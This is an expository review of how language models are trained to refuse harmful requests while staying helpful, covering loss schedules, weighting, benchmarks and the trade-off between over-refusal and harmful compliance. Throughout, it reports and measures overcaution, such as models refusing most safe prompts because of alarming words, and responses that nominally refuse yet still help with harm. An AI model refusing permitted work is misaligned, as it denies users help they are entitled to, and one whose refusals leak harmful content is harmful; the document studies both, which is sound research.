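# Alternating and Blended Objectives in Training Models to Refuse Harmful Requests and Stay Capable

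## The two objectives, the refusal boundary and how it is measured

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a bomb, and to answer all others well. Each aim is represented in training by an objective, a quantity that training raises or lowers. The *suppression objective* pushes a model to refuse forbidden requests, or to be unable to fulfil them. The *capability objective* keeps it skilled and willing on permitted ones. Both objectives change the same parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so an update that serves one objective can partly undo the effect of the other. The *schedule* is the rule that sets which objective acts at each training step, and how strongly. Two schedules built from the same pair of objectives can produce different models.

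### How the objectives act on a model

A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It mostly learns to refuse afterwards, in *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Both stages train the model by reducing a *loss*, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the target. For each parameter, the *gradient* of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises and how fast. A training step moves every parameter a little way against the gradient, and the *learning rate* sets how far. One step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, η is the learning rate and L is the loss.

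Both objectives come in three common forms. One is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model on example answers. For a prompt x with a model answer y, the loss is −log p(y | x), so training raises the probability of that answer. The example serves suppression if y is a refusal and capability if y is a useful reply. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) applied the ordinary SFT loss to harmful prompts but used a more conservative capability objective on harmless ones, penalising the model for drifting from a frozen earlier copy.

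*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers to one prompt, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. Its loss is

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺ | x)/p₀(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)/p₀(y⁻ | x) ] ),

where p₀ is the model before DPO, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer more than it did at the start. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, built such pairs for both objectives. On harmful prompts the better answer was a refusal and the worse one a harmful completion. On harmless prompts they tried two designs, one ranking two helpful answers against each other and one ranking a helpful answer above a refusal. Only the latter tells the model directly that refusing a harmless prompt is a mistake.

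In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the reward that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One grader scores safety (s) and another scores helpfulness (h), each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product h × s. The reward is therefore 0 for a perfectly helpful answer that seriously violates the policy, and also for a safe answer that is completely unhelpful. A refusal that includes an explanation and offers alternatives can still score above 0 on helpfulness.

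### Why training needs both

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that refuses every prompt as perfectly harmless and completely useless. Training on refusals alone moves a model toward this outcome. In one run by López-Ávila and colleagues, the share of safe test prompts that the model refused rose from 2% to 74%. Leaving out training to suppress harmful answers also fails. Röttger and colleagues tested an early instruction-tuned model from Mistral, which the company described as intentionally unmoderated. It answered nearly all of the safe prompts but fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones.

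So developers combine the two, and the main ways of doing so are these:

- A *weighted sum* adds the two losses with fixed weights and trains on the total.
- *Alternating training* spends a block of steps on one objective, then a block on the other, and repeats.
- *Staged training* finishes one objective before starting the other, with no return.
- A *curriculum* changes the weights, or the difficulty of the examples, as training goes on.
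- A *Lagrange multiplier* is a weight on a safety limit that rises while the model breaks the limit and falls when there is slack.
- *Constraint switching* trains on capability while the limit holds and on suppression whenever the model breaks it.
- *Gradient surgery* removes from one objective's gradient the component that opposes the other's, and then updates.

### The refusal boundary

The *refusal boundary* separates the prompts a model refuses from those it answers. In the formal version given by López-Ávila and colleagues, a developer picks a topic and, inside it, a subset of prompts that the model should refuse. The ideal rule T(x) equals 1 for a prompt x in that subset and 0 for every other prompt in the topic. A trained model only approximates T. It refuses each prompt with some probability between 0 and 1, and that probability can be high for harmless prompts too. Whoever deploys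 the model chooses where the subset ends. Their example is politics, where a civics tutor might have to refuse targeted political manipulation while answering factual questions about the same election.

Two rates summarise how well a model does. Following Zbib and colleagues, B is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, or its *over-refusal* rate, and H is the share of harmful prompts that it refuses. A good model has low B and high H. Over-refusal is worst on *borderline prompts*, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones in wording or topic, such as a shopkeeper asking about popular shoplifting methods to look out for.

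Either rate is easy to perfect if the other is ignored, so neither means much alone. Zbib and colleagues tested five Arabic-capable models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts, all written by people. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 8.3% of the harmless prompts (B) and 69.9% of the harmful ones (H), while ALLaM refused 19.4% and 86.2%. Ranking the two models requires deciding how many more refused harmless prompts are acceptable for each additional refused harmful prompt.

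A more basic objection is that teaching a model to sort prompts into ones to answer and ones to refuse may be a mistake. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two versions of a technical question that sought the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic compound. It fully answered the version in neutral engineering language but flatly refused the one with a slightly more suspicious tone. Their remedy is to judge the safety of the output and let the model choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points elsewhere. For a model like that, B and H still make sense on clear-cut prompts, but they lose meaning on ambiguous dual-use prompts, where the best response is neither a refusal nor a full answer.

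### Matched pairs and benchmarks

Few random user prompts lie near the refusal boundary, so they reveal little about where it is. A *matched pair* has one prompt on each side of the boundary, a harmful one and a harmless one that share most of their wording or their topic, such as "kill a person" and "kill a Python process." A model that refuses both or answers both has not placed the boundary between them, however well it scores elsewhere.

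XSTest, the test suite of Röttger and colleagues, works on this principle. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Some types use words with an innocent second meaning, and others use figures of speech, fictional settings, definitions or historical events. The suite also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by editing the safe ones as little as possible. There are fewer unsafe prompts because, in the four types about discrimination and privacy, each one serves as the contrast to two safe prompts. Three of the researchers labelled the responses by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which covers answers that first decline and then help anyway. Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. An alarming word typically triggered the refusal,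 regardless of context.

XSTest is small, and its prompts are single English sentences. Röttger and colleagues say that it can reveal a weakness but that passing it proves little. Newer models soon passed it. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore automated the writing of borderline prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, a lightly safeguarded model, wrote 2,000 harmful seed prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each seed into five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models decided by majority vote whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 borderline prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

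The voting passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe, and the researchers estimate that harmful prompts make up just under 2% of the finished set. That hardly matters for the full set of 80,000, but it may matter more for the hard subset, because selecting prompts that models refuse will also tend to select harmful ones.

The selection also inflates B. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of the hard subset, but Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured 11.12% for the same model on OR-Bench in an audit with different judges. B depends on both the model and the prompt set, so comparing schedules across papers by B is mostly futile unless the papers share both.

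Current frontier models make very few errors on tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model, run without a system prompt, refused none of the harmless but sensitive prompts in the company's test. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 system card that its older standard tests of disallowed content had become relatively saturated, and instead reports results on harder conversations modelled on real use.

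### What a count of refusals leaves out

H counts refusals. It does not count harm, and the two come apart in both directions.

When a model fails to refuse a harmful prompt, the response may still be harmless. Zbib and colleagues had people read 300 responses, including 44 that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. Of those, 25 were harmful or enabling, nine mixed a refusal with some leaked content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user toward something safe. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a similar figure for Olmo-3-7B-Base, a model with no fine-tuning. An automatic grader judged 62% of its non-refusals on unsafe XSTest prompts to be harmful. If roughly six in ten non-refusals are harmful, a model with H = 84% gives harmful answers to about 10% of harmful prompts, not the 16% one might infer from H alone. The ratio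 surely varies between models, though, and a more capable model presumably gives fewer confused answers.

The opposite error is a response that refuses but still helps with the harm. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 declining to name a drug dose and then giving practical details about making the injection safer. A grader that checks for a refusal would credit this response to H. Anthropic's graders, who look for content that helps with the harm, flagged many such responses.

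This difference in what researchers count probably explains much of an apparent contradiction between two studies. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones, which suggests that for most models, more safety comes with more over-refusal. Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open-weight models between over-refusal and *harmful compliance*, the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer. A model can answer a toxic prompt safely, which lowers H without changing harmful compliance. The samples also differ. Hasan and Biswas included Airavata, an Indian model that refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which kept both rates under 1%. Safer models therefore tend to over-refuse more, but not always.

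Graders add their own errors. Searching for stock phrases takes little compute, but it can count an expression of sympathy that begins with "I'm sorry" as a refusal. Language-model graders do better but still make mistakes. On a balanced part of the audit by Zbib and colleagues, the automatic grader gave B = 16.7% and H = 82.0%, while human labels gave B = 23.3% and H = 76.7%. These gaps of five to seven points are as large as many of the differences between training methods that such graders are supposed to detect.

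### Moving the boundary and sharpening it

Suppose a model gives every prompt an internal harm score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for borderline prompts and 2 for harmful ones. With the threshold at 1, the model refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of borderline ones.

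Training can raise H in two ways. It can *move* the boundary by lowering the threshold to 0.5, which raises H to 93% but also raises B to 31%, so the model refuses more harmless prompts. Or it can *sharpen* the boundary by teaching the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart more reliably, so that the harmful scores centre on 3. With the threshold at 1.5, H is again 93%, but B is only 7%. The second boundary is better, but H alone does not show the difference.

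The same picture gives a rough way to tell the cases apart in real data. Let z(p) be the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. Then z(H) − z(B) is the distance between the two centres. It is 2 both for the starting model and after the threshold moves, and 3 after sharpening. The table applies this to published before-and-after rates.

| Change to the model | B | H | Separation |
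|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Fanar (Zbib and colleagues) | 28.8% → 14.0% | 74.7% → 90.0% | 1.22 → 2.36 |
| DPO on Llama 3 8B (Zbib and colleagues) | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% | 2.23 → 2.26 |
| DPO on Qwen2.5-7B (Zbib and colleagues) | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% | 2.33 → 2.35 |
| Adding harmless halves of matched pairs to training (López-Ávila and colleagues) | 32.9% → 4.2% | 91.9% → 87.7% | 1.84 → 2.89 |

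Fine-tuning on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals sharpened the boundary of Fanar, an Arabic-centred model. DPO mostly moved the boundaries of Llama and Qwen, Llama's towards more refusal and Qwen's towards less. In the last row, the model became much better at separating the pairs and somewhat more permissive, but H fell, so H alone would make the change look like a setback. The separation figure assumes normal scores with equal spread, which nobody has checked for these models, so small differences in it are not meaningful.

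Steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations as it generates text, shows the same split without any training. *OPIUM* (2026) applied a standard refusal vector to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which cut compliance with harmful prompts from 32.5% to 14.1% but also cut full compliance with harmless ones from 56.3% to 38.4%. A vector optimised for both objectives left harmful compliance at 27.5% and raised full harmless compliance to 61.3%. Both figures are better than the unsteered model's, but most of the standard vector's reduction in harmful compliance is lost.

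Adding a system prompt looks more like moving the refusal boundary. The one on Anthropic's claude.ai website raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, and its over-refusal rate from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic reports that both rates also rose for all three of the other models it tested with and without the prompt. When error rates are this low, the added over-refusal is small, and a developer may reasonably accept it.

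### A toy problem with one parameter

In a real model the effect of a schedule is tangled up with the data, the grader and billions of parameters. A toy problem isolates it. Let a model have a single parameter θ, its caution, and let the two losses be

- suppression loss: L_S = ½(θ − 1)²
- capability loss: L_C = ½(θ + 1)²

The suppression loss is lowest at θ = 1 and the capability loss at θ = −1. Their gradients are θ − 1 and θ + 1, respectively. With a learning rate of 0.1, a suppression step moves θ to 0.9θ + 0.1 and a capability step moves it to 0.9θ − 0.1, so each step covers a tenth of the distance to that objective's optimum. At θ = 0, both losses are 0.5. A suppression step from there moves θ to 0.1, which lowers the suppression loss to 0.405 and raises the capability loss to 0.605.

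The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which neither objective can improve without the other getting worse. The point θ = 1.5 is not on it, because moving back to θ = 1 lowers both the suppression loss, from 0.125 to 0, and the capability loss, from 3.125 to 2. Between −1 and 1, every move towards one optimum is a move away from the other, so the front is the whole interval from −1 to 1, ends included. In terms of the losses, it is the curve √L_S + √L_C = √2. Strictly inside the interval, the two gradients have opposite signs, which is called *gradient conflict*.

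Being on the front is only weak evidence that a setting is a good choice. Both θ = 0.5 and θ = 1 are on the front, but moving from the first to the second lowers the suppression loss by 0.125 and raises the capability loss by 0.875. Zbib and colleagues apply the same idea to measured models. One result dominates another if its B is no higher and its H no lower, with at least one strictly better, and the undominated results form the front. In their results, raising the required H from 90% to 95% increased B by 7.8 to 23.4 points, depending on the model, and no tested version of Fanar reached 95%.

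The toy example has two limitations. First, it has only one dimension, so two gradients can only point in the same or opposite directions. In a real model they can be at any angle, and an update may help one objective while barely hurting the other. Second, the toy example contains no prompts, so it has no B, no H and no borderline cases. Raising θ resembles lowering the threshold in the harm-score example, but nothing in the toy example corresponds to moving the two centres apart.

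## Fixed weighted sums and mixed training data

In the simplest schedule, the weighted sum, the developer chooses weights w_S and w_C that add up to 1 and trains on the loss

L = w_S L_S + w_C L_C.

The method is also called *scalarisation*, because it combines two losses into one number. The gradient of L is the same weighted sum of the two gradients, so training settles where the two weighted gradients cancel.

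In the toy problem the combined gradient is w_S(θ − 1) + w_C(θ + 1), which equals θ − (w_S − w_C), so training settles at θ = w_S − w_C. Equal weights give θ = 0. Weights of 3:1 in favour of suppression give 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, where the suppression loss is 0.125 and the capability loss is 1.125. With these weights and a learning rate of 0.1, a model that starts at the capability optimum, θ = −1, reaches −0.02 after ten steps and 0.49 after fifty. Training on suppression alone passes 0.5 between the 13th and 14th steps and, without the capability term to stop it there, continues towards 1.

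### Three ways to set the weights

A developer can apply the weights to the losses. Each *batch*, the group of examples used in one training step, then contains both kinds of example, and the code multiplies the average loss on each kind by its weight.

The mix of training data can set the weights instead. If three quarters of the examples in an average batch are harmful prompts with refusals, the expected loss is 0.75 L_S + 0.25 L_C, as Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues derive in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022). In the toy problem at θ = 0.5 with one example per batch, a suppression example moves θ to 0.55 and a capability example moves it to 0.35. With shares of 3:1, the average after one step is still 0.5, even though each individual step moves θ. Alternating between the objectives at random is also a weighted sum in expectation.

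In reinforcement learning, the weights usually go on the graders' scores, and training maximises the weighted total.

Raising a task's loss weight has the same average effect as raising its share of the data, but the model sees fewer of that task's examples. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) combined 10,000 safety examples with ten copies of a 250-example coding set, treating the safety set and each copy as separate tasks. One method drew equally from all eleven tasks and put extra loss weight on whichever lagged behind. The model saw only about 1,136 safety examples in a full pass, and its share of non-toxic answers peaked at 90%. A method that drew more examples from the lagging task reached almost 100%. Both methods adjusted their weights during training, but with fixed weights, too, a large weight on a few examples should not make up for the examples left out.

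A developer who pools two datasets is also choosing weights, because the larger dataset gets more. When Corrado and colleagues pooled a helpfulness set with a safety set, the model scored 6.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness. Drawing equally from both sets raised this to 15.5%, with almost no change in toxicity. With different data and coding as a third task, pooling averaged 51.0 across the benchmarks and equal draws averaged 45.0, so neither method is reliably better.

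### Unequal losses, answer lengths and reward scales

When one loss is much larger than the other, the nominal weights are a poor guide to how much each loss affects training. If the toy capability loss is multiplied by ten, equal weights lead to θ = −0.82 instead of 0, and the suppression weight has to be 0.91 to bring θ back to 0. Xin and colleagues encountered this problem in a computer vision task that combined labelling the objects in street scenes with estimating their depth. The labelling loss was about ten times the depth loss, and most of the models with the best trade-offs were trained with a labelling weight below 0.2.

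Answer length has a similar effect, because refusals tend to be short. Suppose a batch holds 50 refusals of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 50 helpful answers of 300 tokens. If the code averages the loss within each answer first, each kind gets half the weight. If it averages over all 16,500 tokens, the refusals get 9%. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for two popular reinforcement learning algorithms that average differently. GRPO averages within each response, while DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group of responses.

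The order of operations also matters when a developer combines rewards. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. A developer with two rewards can add them before this normalisation, or normalise each separately and then add the results.

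Suppose response A scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, response B scores 0 and 1, and the developer gives safety a weight of 0.75 and helpfulness 0.25. If the developer adds the weighted rewards and then normalises the totals, A's 2.5 becomes an advantage of +1 and B's 0.75 becomes −1, so the model learns to give the unsafe answer. If the developer normalises each reward before adding, A gets +1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and B gets the reverse. The weighted totals are then −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, so the model learns to give the safe answer.

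*Decomposer* (2026), on turning music into computer programs, explains that when rewards are added before normalisation, those that vary most can dominate regardless of the weights. *GDPO* (2026) introduced the remedy of normalising each reward separately. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that adding rewards first also loses information, since responses with the same total get the same advantage even if their individual rewards differ. However, separate normalisation can exaggerate small differences. In a group of two responses with safety scores of 0.98 and 0.99, it treats the gap exactly like one between 0 and 1.

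### What no fixed weight can reach

Any model that minimises a weighted sum with positive weights is on the Pareto front, because lowering one loss without raising the other would lower the sum. Xin and colleagues give the standard result that the converse holds if the losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, so that each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights. The toy losses are convex, and increasing w_S from 0 to 1 moves θ through the whole interval from −1 to 1.

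Suppose a developer has three trained models whose suppression and capability losses are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three are on the Pareto front, because none is better than another on both losses. Their weighted sums are w_C, 0.6 and w_S. Since the weights add up to 1, the smaller of w_C and w_S is at most 0.5, so no fixed weighting selects the middle model. A constraint can make it the best choice, for example if the developer minimises capability loss among models with a suppression loss of at most 0.7.

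*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this geometrically. On a plot of the two losses, outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. Minimising the sum moves the line towards the origin until it touches only one last outcome. The middle model is never that outcome, because it lies on the far side, from the origin, of the line joining the other two. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) had already made this objection to weighted sums in deep learning, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proved that even for linear models, weighted sums cannot in general trace the whole front.

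Being unable to reach the middle model matters only if the developer cares about more than average losses. Choosing between the two extreme models by coin toss for each prompt gives average losses of (0.5, 0.5), better than the middle model on both counts. But a chatbot that is reckless half the time and useless the other half is a poor product, and a developer may well prefer one that is moderately good throughout.

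Multiplying scores is one way to favour the middle model. If each model's score on an objective is 1 minus its loss, the middle model has the highest product, 0.16, and the other two have 0. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 also multiplies helpfulness by safety, but for each answer rather than for the model as a whole.

### Mixing refusals into Arabic fine-tuning

Zbib and colleagues tested how the proportions of training data affect refusal, using 130 training runs on five Arabic-capable models. For the refusal examples, they translated harmful prompts from an English dataset into Modern Standard Arabic and paired them with refusals. The helpful examples came from a separate Arabic instruction dataset.

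Training on refusals alone quickly made all five models refuse most harmless prompts. By step 10, ALLaM, Fanar and Llama were refusing at least 96% of them, and by step 30 both Qwen models were refusing more than 80%. Each step used 32 examples, so all five models had reached these rates after training on fewer than 1,000 refusals.

The models passed through better settings earlier in training. After ten steps of refusals alone, Qwen2.5-7B had B = 18.4% and H = 92.0%, almost the same as the final result of its best mixed run (18.6% and 92.4%). Five steps later, its B had risen to 38.6%. For this model, the helpful examples seem to have made training settle at a good point without improving the trade-off, much like the capability term in the toy problem. Fanar, by contrast, had B = 46.3% and H = 87.5% after five steps of refusals alone, far worse than the 14.0% and 90.0% it reached on mixed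 data.

For the mixed runs, Zbib and colleagues varied the share of refusals from 5% to 30%. For each model, they then picked the run with the lowest B among those with H of at least 90%. The chosen runs had H between 90.0% and 92.8% and B between 14.0% and 22.6%. When they repeated these runs with two more random seeds, H stayed above 90% in every run for four models and in two of three runs for Fanar. They chose the runs using the same test prompts as the reported results, which probably makes those results look slightly better than they should.

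Fanar did best with 20% refusals in the training mix, and the other four models did best with 5%. Since 5% was the smallest share tested, the best share for those four may be lower. The table gives B and H for the mixes at either end of the range in the sweep with default shuffling. The number in brackets is the separation z(H) − z(B), which is higher when the boundary is sharper.

| Model | Before SFT | 30% refusals | 5% refusals |
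|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4%, 86.2% (2.0) | 28.1%, 94.7% (2.2) | 17.7%, 92.4% (2.4) |
| Fanar | 28.8%, 74.7% (1.2) | 14.9%, 88.2% (2.2), with 25% refusals | 8.6%, 79.0% (2.2) |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6%, 79.6% (2.1) | 35.9%, 95.5% (2.1) | 26.1%, 93.5% (2.2) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5%, 71.1% (1.9) | 35.3%, 96.3% (2.2) | 22.6%, 92.0% (2.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3%, 69.9% (1.9) | 30.6%, 96.0% (2.3) | 18.8%, 92.0% (2.3) |

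Fine-tuning on a mixture made every model except Llama better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, with by far the largest gain in Fanar. Changing the mix then mostly shifted the boundary between refusing and answering. Reducing refusals from 30% to 5% of the training data cut Qwen2.5-7B's over-refusal by 12 points and its H by 4, with no visible change in separation. The share of refusals acts much like the weight in the toy problem, which determines the model's position on the front without changing the front.

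These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mix, because Zbib and colleagues did not equalise the number of examples or the amount of training. They tested six mixes on ALLaM, five on Fanar and three on each of the others. The results also depend on when training stops. With 30% refusals, ALLaM's B fell from 39.9% at step 50 to 19.5% at step 200, while H stayed above 92%. A fixed weight determines where training would eventually settle, but a short run may stop well before that.

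The study also compared four ways of ordering the training file: harmless examples first, refusals first, interleaved and random. Random order gave the largest gap between H and B in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance. But the training software reshuffled the examples by default, so the models did not necessarily see them in the intended order, and the result is not evidence against ordered schedules. In one pair of DPO runs on Llama, B was 29.5% when the file put harmless examples first and 74.8% when it put harmful examples first. With one run of each and no control over the real order, Zbib and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of fragility rather than an effect of order.

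The gains from mixed training carried over only partly to other ways of writing Arabic. On Arabizi, which uses Latin letters, H rose for all five models but ranged from 34.8% for Qwen2.5-3B to 88.6% for Llama. So the mix that worked best on the test prompts still worked poorly on some of the prompts that real users would write.

### When more safety data makes a model "over safe"

B and H do not measure whether a model still answers well. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, measured general ability as they added safety data to a fixed set of about 260,000 general examples. They distinguish a "truly safe" model, which identifies what makes a request dangerous, from an "over safe" one, which has only learned to refuse more. Their example is a model that confuses acetaminophen, a common painkiller, with acetomorphine, another name for heroin.

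The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The safety score is the share of harmless responses to 10,000 difficult prompts from the researchers' own search app. The ability score is an average over standard benchmarks.

| Training | Safety data as share of total | Llama: safety, ability | Qwen: safety, ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.8%, 67.3% | 54.5%, 79.5% |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 7% | 70.9%, 67.3% | 69.9%, 79.3% |
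| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 19% | 77.6%, 59.8% | 76.6%, 71.0% |
| Selected data and modified DPO, 14,000 safety examples | 5% | 90.2%, 67.9% | 90.8%, 80.4% |

The first 20,000 examples raised safety by 15 to 17 points with almost no loss of ability. The next 40,000 raised safety by only about seven more points and lowered ability by about eight.

Tan and colleagues attribute the waste to treating all safety data alike. They distinguish prompts with explicitly harmful content but no bad intent, prompts with bad intent but no explicit content, and prompts with both. Adding examples of bad intent stopped helping after about 3,000, but adding examples of explicit content kept helping well beyond that, because the model had to learn facts such as the meanings of slurs and drug names. Their final mix has 10,000 examples of explicit content, 3,000 of bad intent and 1,000 with both.

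Training on the 14,000 examples beat training on 60,000 ordinary ones on the difficult prompts, but the larger dataset scored about one point higher on BeaverTails, an easier public set. The comparison also changes both the data and the training method, because the 14,000-example models used a modified DPO that ignores the less important parts of answers. The main results don't include an over-refusal rate, so they are stronger evidence that too much safety data damages ability than that it makes a model refuse harmless prompts.

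### Combining the objectives inside one loss or reward

Pooling preference pairs creates a further difficulty. In a safety dataset the better answer is the safer one, and in a helpfulness dataset it is the more helpful one, so the two can teach opposite lessons about similar answers. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO), replaced these separate verdicts with one number for each pair. Let s₁ be 1 if the more helpful answer is safe and 0 if not, and let s₂ be the same for the less helpful answer. The target is

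1.5 s₁ − 0.5 s₂ − 0.5.

BFPO's target is 1 if only the more helpful answer is safe, 0.5 if both are, −0.5 if neither is, and −1 if only the less helpful answer is safe. Training pushes the model's preference for the more helpful answer towards a multiple of this target. When both answers are unsafe, the target is negative, so the model learns to prefer the less helpful one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a product of safety and helpfulness, after adding a constant to each. BFPO therefore combines safety and helpfulness in a single objective, but not as a plain weighted sum.

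The experiments with Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO) trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness preference pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. Ordinary DPO on the pooled pairs scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval, but only 39.7% of its answers to prompts seeking harmful content were harmless, compared with 62.9% after training on helpfulness alone. BFPO scored 13.3% on AlpacaEval, and 95.2% of its answers to the harmful prompts were harmless.

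Pooling the data was probably not the main reason DPO did worse than BFPO. IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the better and worse answers instead of an ever wider one, scored 13.2% and 89.8% on the same pooled pairs. Changing the loss, without using a combined label, therefore achieved most of BFPO's advantage over DPO.

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of mixing safety and helpfulness pairs in each batch. Using exactly equal numbers of each gave 92.9% harmless answers and 12.8% on AlpacaEval, while drawing randomly from the pooled data gave 88.8% and 15.6%. The two datasets were the same size, so both methods weighted safety and helpfulness equally on average. If the difference is more than noise, fluctuations between batches matter even when the average weights are identical.

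Blended rewards can also cancel. With equal weights, a response with an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety has a total of 0, the same as a response that is average on both, so it provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues built GD²PO to remove such responses before combining the rewards. The strict version discards every response whose advantages have opposite signs. The softer version divides the absolute value of the weighted total by the sum of the absolute values of its parts and keeps the response if the ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. It would keep a response with advantages of +1 and −0.1, whose ratio is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82, but discard one with +1 and −0.5, whose ratio is 0.33. Training then takes smaller steps on prompts that lost many responses.

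On a task that combined usefulness with harmlessness, these conflicts lasted throughout training. The strict filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 5.60 with GDPO to 5.70, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 5.76 to 5.81. These gains are small, and the scores came from the same reward models used in training.

The strict filter may also discard much of the evidence about where the refusal boundary should be. When a prompt is harmful, a refusal is safe but probably scores low for usefulness, while a full answer is probably useful but unsafe, so the filter would discard both. Liu and colleagues report average reward scores rather than B or H, so their results don't show whether this happens.

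### The case for plain fixed weights

Researchers have proposed many algorithms that adjust the loss weights or gradients during training. In two 2022 studies, researchers argued that most of this effort was unnecessary. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues added the losses with equal weights and used ordinary safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping early (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). No specialised algorithm consistently did better than this method on their image and robot-control tasks, and the specialised algorithms required more computation because most of them compute a separate gradient for every task.

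Xin and colleagues tuned the weights instead. They trained small translation models from English into French and Chinese, using nine data shares and six learning rates, and compared the resulting trade-off front with the results of five methods more elaborate than fixed shares. All five methods produced results on the same front. In most runs, the methods that adjust weights barely changed them. Computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5, and spending the same time training a larger model with fixed shares improved translation into both languages.

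They also explain why earlier papers had reported gains. Switching among just three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed, so a new method could seem better only because the method it was compared with was badly tuned.

These are old results on small models, and Xin and colleagues left open whether they hold for reinforcement learning. Tests on language models since 2025 favour adaptive weights somewhat more, but few compare them against properly tuned fixed weights.

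Corrado and colleagues' adaptive method first trains a specialist model for each task, then gives more weight to the task where the model being trained is furthest behind the specialist. With helpfulness and harmlessness as the two tasks, it averaged 53.5 to 53.8, nearly the same as the 53.2 for equal sampling. With coding added, it averaged 53.2 to 54.4, against 51.0 for the better fixed mix. The only fixed mixes tested were pooling and equal sampling, so a tuned mix might have closed the gap.

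Lu and colleagues make the strongest theoretical reply, arguing that reinforcement learning on language models produces fronts with dents that changing weights can reach and fixed weights cannot. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. Starting from weights that favoured accuracy, one of their adaptive methods raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers from 701 tokens to 619. With equal starting weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. They tested only three fixed weightings, which is too few to show that a dent exists, and none of their objectives concerns refusal.

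*Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a fairer comparison because it tries a range of fixed weights on the term that trains a model to imitate another's outputs. On Llama-3.2-1B, adaptive weighting beat the best fixed weight by 0.65 points (25.03 against 24.38) under one way of sampling tasks and by 0.03 under another. The adaptive method also needed tuning, since two of the four rules tried for how fast its weight should change scored below the best fixed weight.

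Researchers also disagree about how often the objectives conflict. *PiKE* (2025) reports that gradients rarely conflict when large language models are trained on several kinds of data. Refusal may be an exception, since Liu and colleagues measured lasting conflicts between usefulness and harmlessness, though they compared rewards for single responses rather than gradients.

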